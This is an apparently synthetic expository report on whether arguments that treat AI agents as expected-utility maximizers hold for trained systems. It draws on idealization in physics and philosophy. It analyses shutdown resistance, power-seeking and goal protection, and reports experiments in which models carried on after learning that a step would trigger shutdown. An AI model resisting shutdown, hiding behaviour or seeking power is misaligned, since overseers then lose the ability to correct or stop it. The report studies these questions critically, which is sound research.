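# Modeling AI agents as expected-utility maximizers: which conclusions survive de-idealization

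## The utility maximizer as a model of AI agents

An expected-utility maximizer assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome its acts might bring about, and picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Economists have used this model as a theory of rational choice since the 1940s. Since the late 2000s, researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have also used it to model very capable AI systems. Many of the best-known arguments in AI safety start from it, including the argument that such a system would resist shutdown.

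No existing AI system is exactly an expected-utility maximizer. Developers train today's systems on data rather than writing a utility function into them. This mismatch alone does not refute arguments based on the model, since physicists learn a great deal from frictionless surfaces and planets treated as points. But each conclusion needs to be checked separately to see whether it still holds for the imperfect systems people actually build or depends on the model's idealizations.

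### Outcomes, utilities and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the idea with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. There are three possible outcomes: the walker ends up dry but encumbered, dry and unencumbered, or wet. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and the walker's utilities for the three outcomes are 5, 10 and 0. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should take the umbrella. In general, the expected utility of an act A is

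EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P is the probability of the outcome if the agent does A, and U is its utility.

Expected utility depends on how far apart the outcomes are as well as on their order. If the walker's outcomes keep their order but their utilities change to 4, 8 and 2, taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the advice flips. The standard way to set these distances, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We adjust the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller finds it exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff is then 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the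 way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

Utility in this sense summarizes preferences. It need not track money or pleasure, and both a miser and a person who gives everything away can have a utility function.

### The four axioms

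Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. A lottery is any list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or regards them as exactly equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
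- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Nothing is so wonderful or terrible that no odds could offset it.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and some third thing C is better than the same gamble with B in A's place.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms is coherent. The usual defence of the axioms is that violating them leaves the agent worse off. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The diner pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, accepts a free swap to onion, then a free swap to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less.

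Independence is harder to motivate, because most people violate it. In a version of the Allais paradox that Yudkowsky adapts, most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first preceded by a coin toss, with heads paying nothing. Someone with both preferences will pay a penny before the toss to switch to the $5 million gamble and, if the coin comes up tails, will pay another penny to switch back to the $1 million.

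Completeness is the most contested of the four axioms as a requirement of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think a rational agent need not be able to make this comparison. An agent that leaves the two options unranked has incomplete preferences, which is different from judging them equally good.

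According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The theorem does not imply that any real agent satisfies the axioms, that a coherent agent wants any particular thing, or that an agent represents utilities internally. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows. The administrator acts as if there were a consistent price on a life, but may never think of such a figure.

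AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above every other. Even a robot that twitches at random maximizes a utility function that ranks its exact sequence of twitches highest. The coherence axioms alone therefore predict almost nothing. To get a prediction, a writer has to add an assumption about what the utility function depends on, for instance that it depends on how many chess games the agent wins and not on its exact movements during play. Much of the force of the AI arguments comes from this added assumption.

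### Why writers on AI adopted the model

Expected utility theory can be used to advise agents on how to choose or to predict how they will choose. It predicts human choices poorly. Writers on AI still use it to predict what machines will do, arguing that a sufficiently capable machine would meet the theory's standard even though people don't.

At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would, in the limit, become a rational economic agent. The published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), starts from the claim that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can lose resources without gaining anything it values. Competitors in a market, or in evolution, exploit only the weaknesses they have already found. Omohundro expected a self-modifying machine to look for all its possible weaknesses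 and remove them whenever doing so took few enough resources.

Yudkowsky's version is more guarded. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and that a real machine would fall short of it. But he argues that if its mistakes are too subtle for humans to spot, humans will do best to think of it as coherent, and that expected utility is the obvious default framework until a better one is found.

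*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) relies much less on the axioms. Its main requirement is that agents be skilled at working out means to ends. Bostrom uses this to argue for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue many of the same means. He also doubts one of the standard arguments for coherence, observing that an agent who expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or who refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs.

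Others reject the inference to coherence more broadly. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the argument that advanced agents will avoid self-defeating choices and must therefore look like maximizers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory at all. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is sceptical of the arguments for the model but still assumes it, calling it a substantive assumption but the standard one in the field. The model remains in use partly because its generality is convenient. Expected-utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so a theorist can reason about an agent without knowing what it wants, as people expect to have to do with an unfamiliar AI.

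Four conclusions drawn from the model recur throughout the literature:

- AI agents would seek power, because, as Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) puts it for a chess-playing machine, more resources help it play better chess.
- They would resist shutdown, because a chess robot that someone has turned off wins no more games.
- They would protect their goals from change, because an agent with a different goal tomorrow will stop working for the one it has today.
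- They would defer to humans when uncertain: Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show that a robot unsure of what a person wants has reason to leave its off switch working, provided the person chooses well enough.

The first three are warnings and the fourth is a proposed remedy. All four use the same kind of agent, so a critic who rejects the model to avoid the warnings also loses this argument for the remedy.

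### What a trained system is

The AI systems now in wide use are built around large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program gives the network a passage, measures how badly it predicted what came next, calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect that error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called gradient descent, and developers run it over trillions of words.

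In a further stage, the network answers questions or attempts tasks, and a human rater, another model or an automatic check (such as running tests on code) scores each attempt. The training program uses these scores as rewards, adjusting the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also connect the network to software that lets it act. In the arrangement Tarsney describes, a user supplies an objective, the language model draws up a plan, and the surrounding program carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model.

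Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an act or to a set of probabilities over acts. Nobody has written down a list of outcomes and their utilities. The reward, which is easily mistaken for such a list, shaped the parameters during training, and the finished system can run without it. Training may have left something inside the network that works like a utility function, or a patchwork of habits that resembles one only in some situations. Gradient descent guarantees neither result, and no step in it tests whether the policy satisfies the four axioms.

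In a 2008 talk, Omohundro allowed that the first AI systems might have goals that were only implicit in a complicated algorithm, but he expected the systems to make those goals explicit as they improved themselves. So the gap between the maximizer and a trained network was visible from the beginning, but it was unclear how much the gap mattered.

### Models, targets and friction

Philosophers of science distinguish a model, the simplified thing a theorist reasons about, from its target system, the real thing the theorist hopes to learn about. In this report, the model is the expected-utility maximizer and the target is trained AI systems, present or future.

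Galileo's work on motion is the classic case. He rolled balls down inclined planes and reasoned about what would happen on a perfectly smooth plane, or in a fall without air. Without friction or air, all bodies gain speed at the same rate whatever their weight, and the distance they fall grows with the square of the time. Galileo knew that no stone dropped from a tower behaves exactly this way.

Galileo's law omits the colour of the stone, which doesn't commit anyone to anything false. Setting air resistance to zero is an idealization, a deliberate distortion made for a purpose. (The philosopher Ernan McMullin used the word more widely: according to the lecture chapter *Idealisation*, he counted leaving out irrelevant features as one kind.) The same distinction applies to the AI model. A theorist who doesn't mention what chips the agent runs on has omitted something, while one who assumes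 that the agent ranks every pair of outcomes has asserted something that is probably false of any trained network.

De-idealization means restoring what a model leaves out, or comparing the model with something more realistic, to see which conclusions still hold. Calling the model unrealistic does not show which ones do. *Idealisation* uses the example of a skydiver. Without air, the skydiver's speed is g × t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time since the jump. After one second the formula gives 9.8 metres per second, which is nearly right. After thirty seconds it gives 294 metres per second, but a real skydiver, falling belly-down, would have levelled off long before at about 55. The conclusion about speed after one second still holds when air resistance is included, while the conclusion that the skydiver keeps speeding up is an artefact of leaving it out.

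Conclusions about a perfectly coherent agent may not hold for an almost coherent one, because a limiting case can differ from the cases that approach it. As a capsule of radius one grows longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2. The ratio for an infinitely long capsule is exactly 2, so the infinite case is a good guide to long finite ones. As a sphere grows, the same ratio approaches zero, but an infinite sphere fills all of space and has no surface, so it is a bad guide to the surface of any finite sphere. Omohundro's rational economic agent is explicitly a limit, reached by removing every irrationality. An almost coherent AI might behave almost like that agent, as a long capsule resembles an infinite one, or some conclusions might hold only when no incoherence remains.

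The off-switch result could depend on its model's idealizations in a way that is easy to miss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the robot's reasoning, when the human is rational, as exactly analogous to a theorem that information never has negative expected value. Bostrom had already warned that this kind of model rests on idealizations that often fail in the real world, such as the assumption that agents cannot see into one another. Whether the off-switch result needs the same assumptions has to be checked separately, since the answer might differ for power-seeking or goal protection.

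Physicists can also change a system to fit the idealized model. In a vacuum chamber, for example, a feather falls almost like a bowling ball. If further training made AI systems steadily more coherent, it would similarly bring them closer to the expected-utility model. For current systems, and any that remain imperfectly coherent, each conclusion has to be checked separately to see whether it still holds approximately, as the law of fall does for a heavy ball in ordinary air, or depends on the idealization.

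## What kind of idealization the model is

How to check a conclusion about the utility maximizer depends on why the theorist idealized. A physicist who sets friction to zero because the equations are too hard to solve with it should be able to say how to put it back. If she leaves it out because it doesn't affect the result, she should be able to show that it doesn't. Anyone who models an AI system as a utility maximizer has a similar obligation, and which one depends on what the model is for.

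### McMullin on simplifying models and situations

Most later discussion of idealization starts from Ernan McMullin's article *Galilean Idealization* (1985). McMullin distinguishes construct idealization, in which a scientist simplifies the model, such as by treating a planet as a point, from causal idealization, in which the scientist simplifies the situation, as Galileo did in his experiment with inclined planes. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, quotes McMullin's account of Galileo's insight that people can understand a complicated set of causes only by taking each cause separately and then combining them. The utility maximizer is a construct idealization, while a safety test that puts a trained system in a simple artificial environment is a causal one.

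McMullin also divides construct idealization into two kinds. In formal idealization, scientists simplify or omit something they know to be relevant, and later restore it. A theorist does this by assuming that an AI agent can think without using time or compute. In material idealization, scientists leave something unspecified and fill it in as they learn more. Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, for example, left open what the nucleus was made of, and a model of an AI agent can leave open whether the agent is a neural network.

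The main example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron orbits a nucleus as a planet orbits the sun. Bohr treated the nucleus as fixed, as if it were infinitely heavy. He used Newton's mechanics for the electron, although it moves fast enough for relativity to matter. He also assumed that an electron in one of its permitted orbits gives off no light, which contradicted the electrodynamics of the day. Luo and Chua (2026) recount in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that the model still yielded a value correct to three figures for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits.

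Physicists then relaxed the assumptions one at a time. Letting the nucleus move slightly removed most of a small remaining error in the predicted spectrum of ionized helium. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld worked out the orbits using relativity, which accounted for the fine structure of hydrogen, the splitting of what had looked like single spectral lines into close pairs. Sommerfeld's results reduce to Bohr's for an electron moving much more slowly than light, so the relativistic correction refined the model without overturning it. McMullin argued from cases like this that when a model itself suggests the corrections and they work, the original model must have captured something of the real structure of the atom.

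Schindler (2017), in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, disagrees, based on the historical record. Sommerfeld added elliptical orbits to Bohr's circular ones rather than replacing them, and he rated the circular ones as the most likely. Both he and Bohr wanted to fit the spectral data, and neither described the change as removing a simplification. The resulting model gave the right formula for the fine structure but was badly wrong, since electrons do not travel in orbits. The physicist Ralph Kronig called the agreement perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics.

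Schindler's objection matters for AI because successfully correcting one idealization shows only that the results don't depend on that idealization. Sommerfeld showed that Bohr's results did not depend on ignoring relativity, but he did not test whether electron orbits exist. Likewise, a theorist might show that a utility maximizer with limited computing power still seeks resources. That result would be useful, but it would not establish whether trained systems have anything like a utility function.

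### Weisberg's three kinds

*Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg 2007) sorts idealizations by what the scientist is ultimately trying to represent and by what justifies the distortion. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice 2013) summarizes the scheme with examples.

In Galilean idealization, as Weisberg uses the term, scientists distort a model to make it tractable. They still aim at a complete and accurate description, so they have no reason to keep the distortion once better mathematics or faster computers make it unnecessary.

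In minimalist idealization, scientists keep only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. For example, one can derive Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, by assuming that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but in a thin gas the collisions don't affect the prediction, so nobody needs to correct the assumption later. On Michael Strevens's account, which Weisberg cites, the assumption is there to show readers that collisions are irrelevant.

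In multiple-models idealization, scientists build several incompatible models and don't expect to find a single best one. They do this because the qualities they want in a model trade off against each other. A more precise model, for instance, usually applies to fewer cases. The US National Weather Service uses three inconsistent models because it predicts the weather better with all three than with any one.

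### Six readings of the utility maximizer

Weisberg's scheme supplies three ways to understand the utility maximizer, and work on rational choice, evolution and AI suggests three more.

One can treat the model as a tractable first approximation. Yudkowsky comes close to this when he grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. A defender of this reading has to show how to correct the model and how large the corrections are. Bakshi borrows an example from the philosopher John Norton that shows what success looks like. For a falling body of unit mass with air resistance proportional to its speed, the speed after time t is

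v = (g/μ)(1 − e^(−μt)) = gt − gμt²/2 + …,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the strength of the resistance. The frictionless formula keeps only the first term, gt. The next term shows roughly how wrong it is. If μ is 0.1 per second, the frictionless speed is about 5% too high after one second and 58% too high after ten. To do the same for AI, a defender would need a quantity that plays the part of μ. A score for how coherent a system's preferences are would supply half of it. The other half is a theory of how much less a system resists shutdown, say, as its score falls.

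Such corrections can be awkward even in physics. Wayne's *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* discusses Galileo's pendulums, where air resistance depends partly on the square of the speed. The frictionless formula works well for a short time. Over a long time, however weak the resistance, the swings shrink and their period changes, and the usual method of adding small corrections one by one fails. Another method gives accurate answers, but to use it physicists have to assume in advance that the solution is periodic. An AI agent that departs only slightly from coherence at each choice might similarly end up far from the ideal after thousands of choices, so a correction that works for one decision could fail for a long project.

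On a minimalist reading, the defender has to show that coherence makes the difference. Cases from the previous section cast doubt on this for power-seeking. The robot that twitches at random counts as coherent but has no use for power, and the diner with circular preferences about pizza toppings is incoherent but still needs money to buy pizza. Having a goal that extra resources would help achieve and being good at finding means to it seem to matter more than coherence. Bostrom's version of the argument rests mainly on skill at finding means.

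The utility maximizer also differs from Boyle's law in where its false assumptions probably lie. A minimal model is accurate about the factors that matter and makes false assumptions only about the rest. In the utility-maximizer model, the axioms are supposed to be what matters, but they are probably false of trained systems. A minimalist therefore has to argue that real systems are coherent in the respects the conclusion depends on, even if they are incoherent in others.

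A defender could instead offer the utility maximizer as one model among several. Others might treat a trained system as a predictor of text, a collection of habits that reward has strengthened, or a planner that stops at the first option that is good enough. These models conflict, but each could be useful for some questions. The maximizer model is very general and therefore imprecise. A theorist can derive from it that an agent would want resources, but not which resources or when. The defender has to say what the other models add and which one to trust when they disagree. Weather forecasters can decide which model to trust by comparing yesterday's forecasts with today's weather, but people arguing about future AI have no equivalent record for the systems that worry them most.

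A fourth reading treats expected-utility maximization as a norm of rationality. *Change in the Decision Sciences* (Weirich 2018) shows how to remove idealizations from such a model. Weirich begins with an agent who knows exactly what would follow from each option and can evaluate it without effort. For this agent, a rational choice is one with the highest utility. He then drops the assumption of full knowledge. The agent now has only probabilities, so a rational choice is one with the highest expected utility. When the agent is certain, the new rule gives the same answer as the old one.

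Weirich then limits how many considerations the agent can weigh without effort. Such an agent can save work by ignoring everything that would happen whichever option it chose. If those shared events are worth 100, two options with total values of 105 and 104 keep the same order when the agent counts only their own consequences, worth 5 and 4. When finding the best option would take more effort than the decision is worth, an agent that settles for less has a good excuse and is not irrational.

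All this refines a standard without predicting that anyone will meet it. *Normative Models and Their Success* (Beck and Jahn 2021) describes an experiment by Han Bleichrodt and colleagues that illustrates the difference. Participants ranked medical treatments, some offering extra years of life for certain and others offering a gamble between extra years and immediate death. The researchers fitted one model to how people chose and derived from it an expected-utility model of how they should have chosen. Where the two models differed, the researchers took the expected-utility model to be right and the person to be mistaken. Someone predicting the behaviour of an AI system has to count such a difference against the prediction instead.

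The norm reading therefore needs a further premise, that capable systems will do what rationality requires. Even with that premise, it may not imply that they maximize expected utility. Beck and Jahn argue that transitivity is the only one of the four axioms that we can confidently say agents ought to satisfy. They regard independence as disputed, and completeness and continuity as assumed mostly for mathematical convenience. If they are right, a system could be perfectly rational and still leave many options unranked.

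Biologists use some models only to show that something is possible. Many animals fight with restraint, which was puzzling because natural selection seemed to favour any individual that fought harder and took the prize. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price answered this puzzle with the Hawk-Dove game, which Rohwer and Rice analyse. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt. Doves retreat from hawks and share with other doves. Suppose the prize adds V to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts C, with C larger than V. When two hawks meet, each gets (V − C)/2 on average, which is a loss. A hawk that meets a dove gets V and the dove gets nothing, while two doves get V/2 each. If V is 2 and C is 10, hawks and doves both average 0.8 when a fifth of the population are hawks. The population settles at that mix, and most contests end without injury even though selection acts only on individuals.

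The game assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and pairs off at random. Rohwer and Rice argue that it fits none of Weisberg's kinds of idealization, because biologists don't plan to correct these assumptions and don't claim that the game picks out the causes of restraint in any actual species. Rohwer and Rice call this hypothetical pattern idealization.

The utility maximizer works well on this reading. The chess robot shows that a machine could resist being switched off without hating its makers or fearing death, because the goal of winning at chess can be enough. This argument requires only a consistent story, so it shows that such resistance is possible but not how likely it is. A writer who goes on to conclude that advanced AI probably will resist shutdown has switched to a more demanding reading.

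Omohundro uses the model as a forecast. He argues that systems will come closer to it as they become more capable. Incoherence in today's systems doesn't refute this reading, but its defender has to show that something, such as competition, training or self-modification, pushes systems towards coherence. As with the capsule and the sphere, the conclusion also has to hold near the limit and not only at it. In physics, some conclusions do and others don't. Theorists long explained boiling and similar transitions by assuming infinitely many molecules, and Luo and Chua cite later work showing that a large finite number is enough. By contrast, in general relativity, shrinking the cosmological constant towards zero makes a curved universe resemble a flat one in many respects, but the way energy behaves changes abruptly when the constant reaches zero.

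Being close to coherent on average may not be enough for the model's conclusions to hold, either. A system could rank every pair of options except the few that compare being switched off with staying on. It would be nearly an expected-utility maximizer by almost any measure, but the usual argument that it would resist shutdown would fail, because that argument depends on the preference the system lacks.

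### Earman's principle and its critics

In 2004, the philosopher of physics John Earman proposed a test that applies if we use the model to learn about real systems. As Luo and Chua report it, an effect is not genuine if it disappears when we remove the idealizations. For example, if maximizers resisted shutdown but otherwise similar agents with incomplete preferences did not, shutdown resistance would be an artefact of assuming that preferences are complete.

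The principle works in only one direction, because an effect that survives one correction may still depend on another false assumption. The principle also doesn't determine what should replace the removed assumption. An agent that cannot rank two options might keep what it has, pick at random or ask a person, and agents that follow these different rules could behave quite differently when someone tries to switch them off.

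Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that philosophers have made removing idealizations sound much too easy. Scientists often begin with something simple, so they have no list of missing parts to restore. The usual account instead assumes that they begin with the world in full detail and remove parts they can later put back. The utility maximizer is a clear case of a model that began simple, since von Neumann and Morgenstern did not arrive at their axioms by studying a neural network and leaving out details.

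Drawing on the economist Marcel Boumans, Knuuttila and Morgan distinguish between assuming that an inconvenient factor is absent, treating it as too small to matter, and holding it constant. Someone who models an AI system as a utility maximizer typically does all three, by leaving out training, ignoring the time and computation that thinking takes, and keeping the agent's goals fixed. These factors may also depend on one another. An agent with limited time and computation may come to rely on rules of thumb, and further training may turn some of those rules into goals. Adding one factor back can therefore require the theorist to rebuild the rest of the model.

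Knuuttila and Morgan call this rebuilding "recomposing" and describe three other tasks that de-idealization can involve: reformulating the mathematics, giving abstract concepts concrete content, and fitting the model to a particular situation. For AI, much of the difficulty lies in the last two. The modeler has to decide what counts as an outcome for a language model, and what counts as the agent when a network, the program around it and a user's instructions jointly determine what happens.

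Robert Batterman goes further in his objection, holding that adding detail to a minimal model to improve it is self-defeating, because the model explains by showing which details are irrelevant. He has also argued that some explanations in physics require infinite idealizations. Angela Potochnik argues that idealizations in science are rampant and unchecked. She says scientists often don't want to remove them, because a simplified model can represent the important causes better and because people sometimes couldn't cope with the unsimplified version.

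If Batterman and Potochnik are right, it may be a mistake to demand that users of the utility maximizer de-idealize it. But their argument is most persuasive for models we already have some reason to trust. The Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, is now a standard example of a minimal model. Luo and Chua point out that for decades many physicists thought it had little to do with real materials, and changed their minds in the 1960s largely because new measurements agreed with it. The utility maximizer has no comparable record as a model of trained AI systems.

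### Luo and Chua's three procedures

Luo and Chua accept much of this criticism but think it targets an unreasonable standard, which they call full de-idealization and which requires showing that a model approaches a complete description of the world. Nobody has a complete description. If justification required one, physicists in the 1920s would have had no grounds for using Bohr's model, since they knew nothing about the inside of the proton. Luo and Chua ask a scientist to show only that the idealized model is close enough, in the respects that matter, to a more realistic one, which may itself contain idealizations. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions.

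They describe three procedures for showing this. The most rigorous stays within a single family of models and varies a parameter. The ideal gas law is

PV = nRT,

where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is temperature. It assumes that molecules take up no space and exert no forces on one another. Johannes van der Waals's equation relaxes both assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

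Here *a* measures the attraction between molecules and *b* the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law, so the equation shows when the simpler law is accurate enough to use. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, van der Waals's equation with standard values of *a* and *b* gives a pressure about 0.4% below the ideal gas prediction. For the same amount of gas at the same temperature in a quarter-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 100 bar and van der Waals's equation about 62 bar.

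The ideal gas law implies that a gas stays a gas however hard one squeezes it. Van der Waals's equation corrects the law and allows the gas to turn into a liquid, as real gases can. By Earman's principle, the gas that never liquefies is therefore an artefact of the idealization. The inverse relation between pressure and volume survives the correction as long as the gas is thin.

A theorist could treat the utility maximizer similarly by adding a parameter for reliability. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella had an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. Suppose the walker takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)), where β measures how sensitive the walker is to a difference of one unit. The walker chooses at random when β is 0, correctly 73% of the time when β is 1, and correctly more than 99% of the time when β is 5. As β grows without limit, the walker approaches an exact maximizer.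 The theorist can then ask how low β can go before a given conclusion fails. But β captures only random error, so no value of it describes an agent with missing preferences or one whose goals change with the wording of a request. Luo and Chua acknowledge the general problem that assumptions can be too entangled for any single parameter to isolate one of them.

Where that happens, they recommend comparing different models, and their main example is the black hole. The earliest exact models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained a singularity, where gravity becomes infinitely strong. Physicists long suspected that the singularity was an artefact of the symmetry, but they couldn't test this by relaxing the symmetry, because the equations became too hard to solve. In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking used a different kind of mathematics, which treated a singularity as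 a place where the path of a particle or a light ray ends. They proved that singularities occur under general conditions, without assuming any symmetry. The proofs also assumed that regions form from which even outgoing light is pulled inwards. In 2009 Demetrios Christodoulou showed how such regions can form.

The equivalent for AI would be to derive power-seeking or shutdown resistance from a model without a utility function. For this to count, the conclusion has to mean much the same thing in both models. Luo and Chua argue that the two notions of a singularity are close enough, even though they are defined differently and don't always coincide. The meaning of "power" could easily differ more between models. A proof that an agent tends to keep its options open would only weakly support the claim that it would seize control of a company.

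Luo and Chua also allow comparisons between different subjects. For example, the argument that gravitational waves carry energy relies partly on their resemblance to light and radio waves, which are known to carry energy. Similar equations aren't enough to support this argument, so physicists also have to show that the two kinds of wave behave alike physically. The same caution applies to arguments that compare AI systems with firms in a market or with evolving organisms.

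The third procedure is to compare the model with measurements repeatedly as scientists refine it, and to check whether the remaining errors shrink in varied circumstances. One correct prediction is only weak evidence. When astronomers first used Newton's law of gravitation to calculate how fast the moon's orbit rotates, they got about half the observed rate, and some began to doubt the law. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation a step further and removed the discrepancy. The Bohr–Sommerfeld model, by contrast, had early successes but then developed discrepancies that no refinement could remove, and physicists began to abandon it even before they had a replacement.

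Luo and Chua concede that some readers will regard this last procedure as ordinary testing rather than de-idealization. Whatever it is called, even a very good fit could still be a coincidence. Sommerfeld's formula for the fine structure matched the measurements although the model behind it was wrong. A long record of good fits across different settings makes coincidence less likely. Astronomers could build such a record because they could keep observing the moon while they improved the theory. Many arguments about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, so for now researchers can test the model only on those systems' predecessors.

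## Writing down the conclusion, the target system and the assumptions

To de-idealize the utility maximizer, a theorist needs a definite claim to check, and "advanced AI will seek power" is too vague. It leaves open how much power the AI would seek, which systems count as advanced AI, and what the theorist assumes about them. A theorist who settles these points only after relaxing an assumption can nearly always find some version of the claim that still holds.

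### How strong the conclusion is

Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence joins a claim about which means would be useful to agents with a claim about what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two and adds a third, which arguments for catastrophe need:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
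- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. A utility maximizer can reason the same way. If the money is worth 10 to an agent and the harm to others is worth −50, robbery has a utility of −40, so the agent does not rob the bank. Its preferences are coherent, even though the money would still be useful to it.

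Goal Pursuit also leaves open how far an agent will go. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. An AI agent that asks for more computing time to finish a job is pursuing a resource, but we would learn little from a thousand such requests about whether it would overpower the people who refuse them.

Someone worried about AI may not need to show that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true. Tarsney sets out an argument that starts from a more modest claim. If agents tend by default to want power, developers will find it hard to be very confident, before deploying a new agent, that training has removed the tendency. If the agent is also far more capable than people, even a small chance of failure matters. But the conclusion to write down for this argument is "we can't rule this out", which is weaker than a forecast.

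In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad finds similar gaps in the argument about shutdown. Staying on would help an agent achieve many goals, but this doesn't show that the agent will try to stay on, because it may have several goals at once, including respecting what people want. There is even less reason to expect it to try when its acts would lead to human extinction, since extinction would defeat many of the goals an agent might have, such as pleasing its users.

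The claim that an agent would resist shutdown is also separate from the claim that it would seek power. Suppose someone proves that an agent trying to disempower humanity would resist shutdown. The proof would answer the objection that people could turn such an agent off, but it would give no reason to expect anyone to build one.

### Which systems it is about

The essay *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes two hypotheses that people often conflate. One is that the first AI systems with human-like general abilities will behave as if they maximize a utility function. The other is that AI systems will behave more and more like this as they improve well beyond human level. The essay suggests that pressures towards coherence grow with capability, so the second hypothesis could be true even if the first is false.

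Researchers can put the same choice to a current model a thousand times, reword it, or compare copies of the model saved at different stages of training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) makes the last comparison with the language model OLMo-3 to study training in which an automatic check scores the answers. It treats instrumental convergence as conditional, something that capability and goal-directedness may produce in some circumstances. The test covers reasoning associated with a model evading shutdown, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour and three similar categories. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1, with a cutoff of 0.5 for counting it as instrumental. The result describes what one model writes in a test, which bears on Goal Pursuit only indirectly, because a model can write down a reason to evade shutdown without evading it.

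Thorstad breaks the inference from current systems to future ones into three claims: (1) some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations; (2) so, without substantial intervention, some future systems will too; (3) so some future systems will resist even when their acts would lead to catastrophe. Thorstad expects sceptics to accept the first two claims and dispute the third. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, for example, models working through a list of maths problems learned that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script, and some managed to carry on, but the work they continued was not dangerous.

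Reassuring results are just as hard to extend to future systems. A current model may accept shutdown because of how its developers trained it, and the next developer may train differently. A claim about future systems becomes partly testable once the theorist names the features it depends on, such as training on long tasks where only the final result earns a reward. Researchers can then compare current systems that have had more or less of that training.

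The situation needs specifying as well as the system. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because obeying a request to shut down isn't always desirable. For example, a hospital monitoring system should ignore an off command from an intruder.

### The assumptions behind shutdown resistance

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem is a good example because Thornley states its assumptions. As Thorstad presents it, an agent has a shutdown button that somebody may press. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Suppose the chances of a press are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, and the agent's future is worth 10 to it if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. Making a press less likely has an expected utility of 9.2,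 and making one more likely has an expected utility of 2.8, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If the two values are swapped, it tries to get the button pressed.
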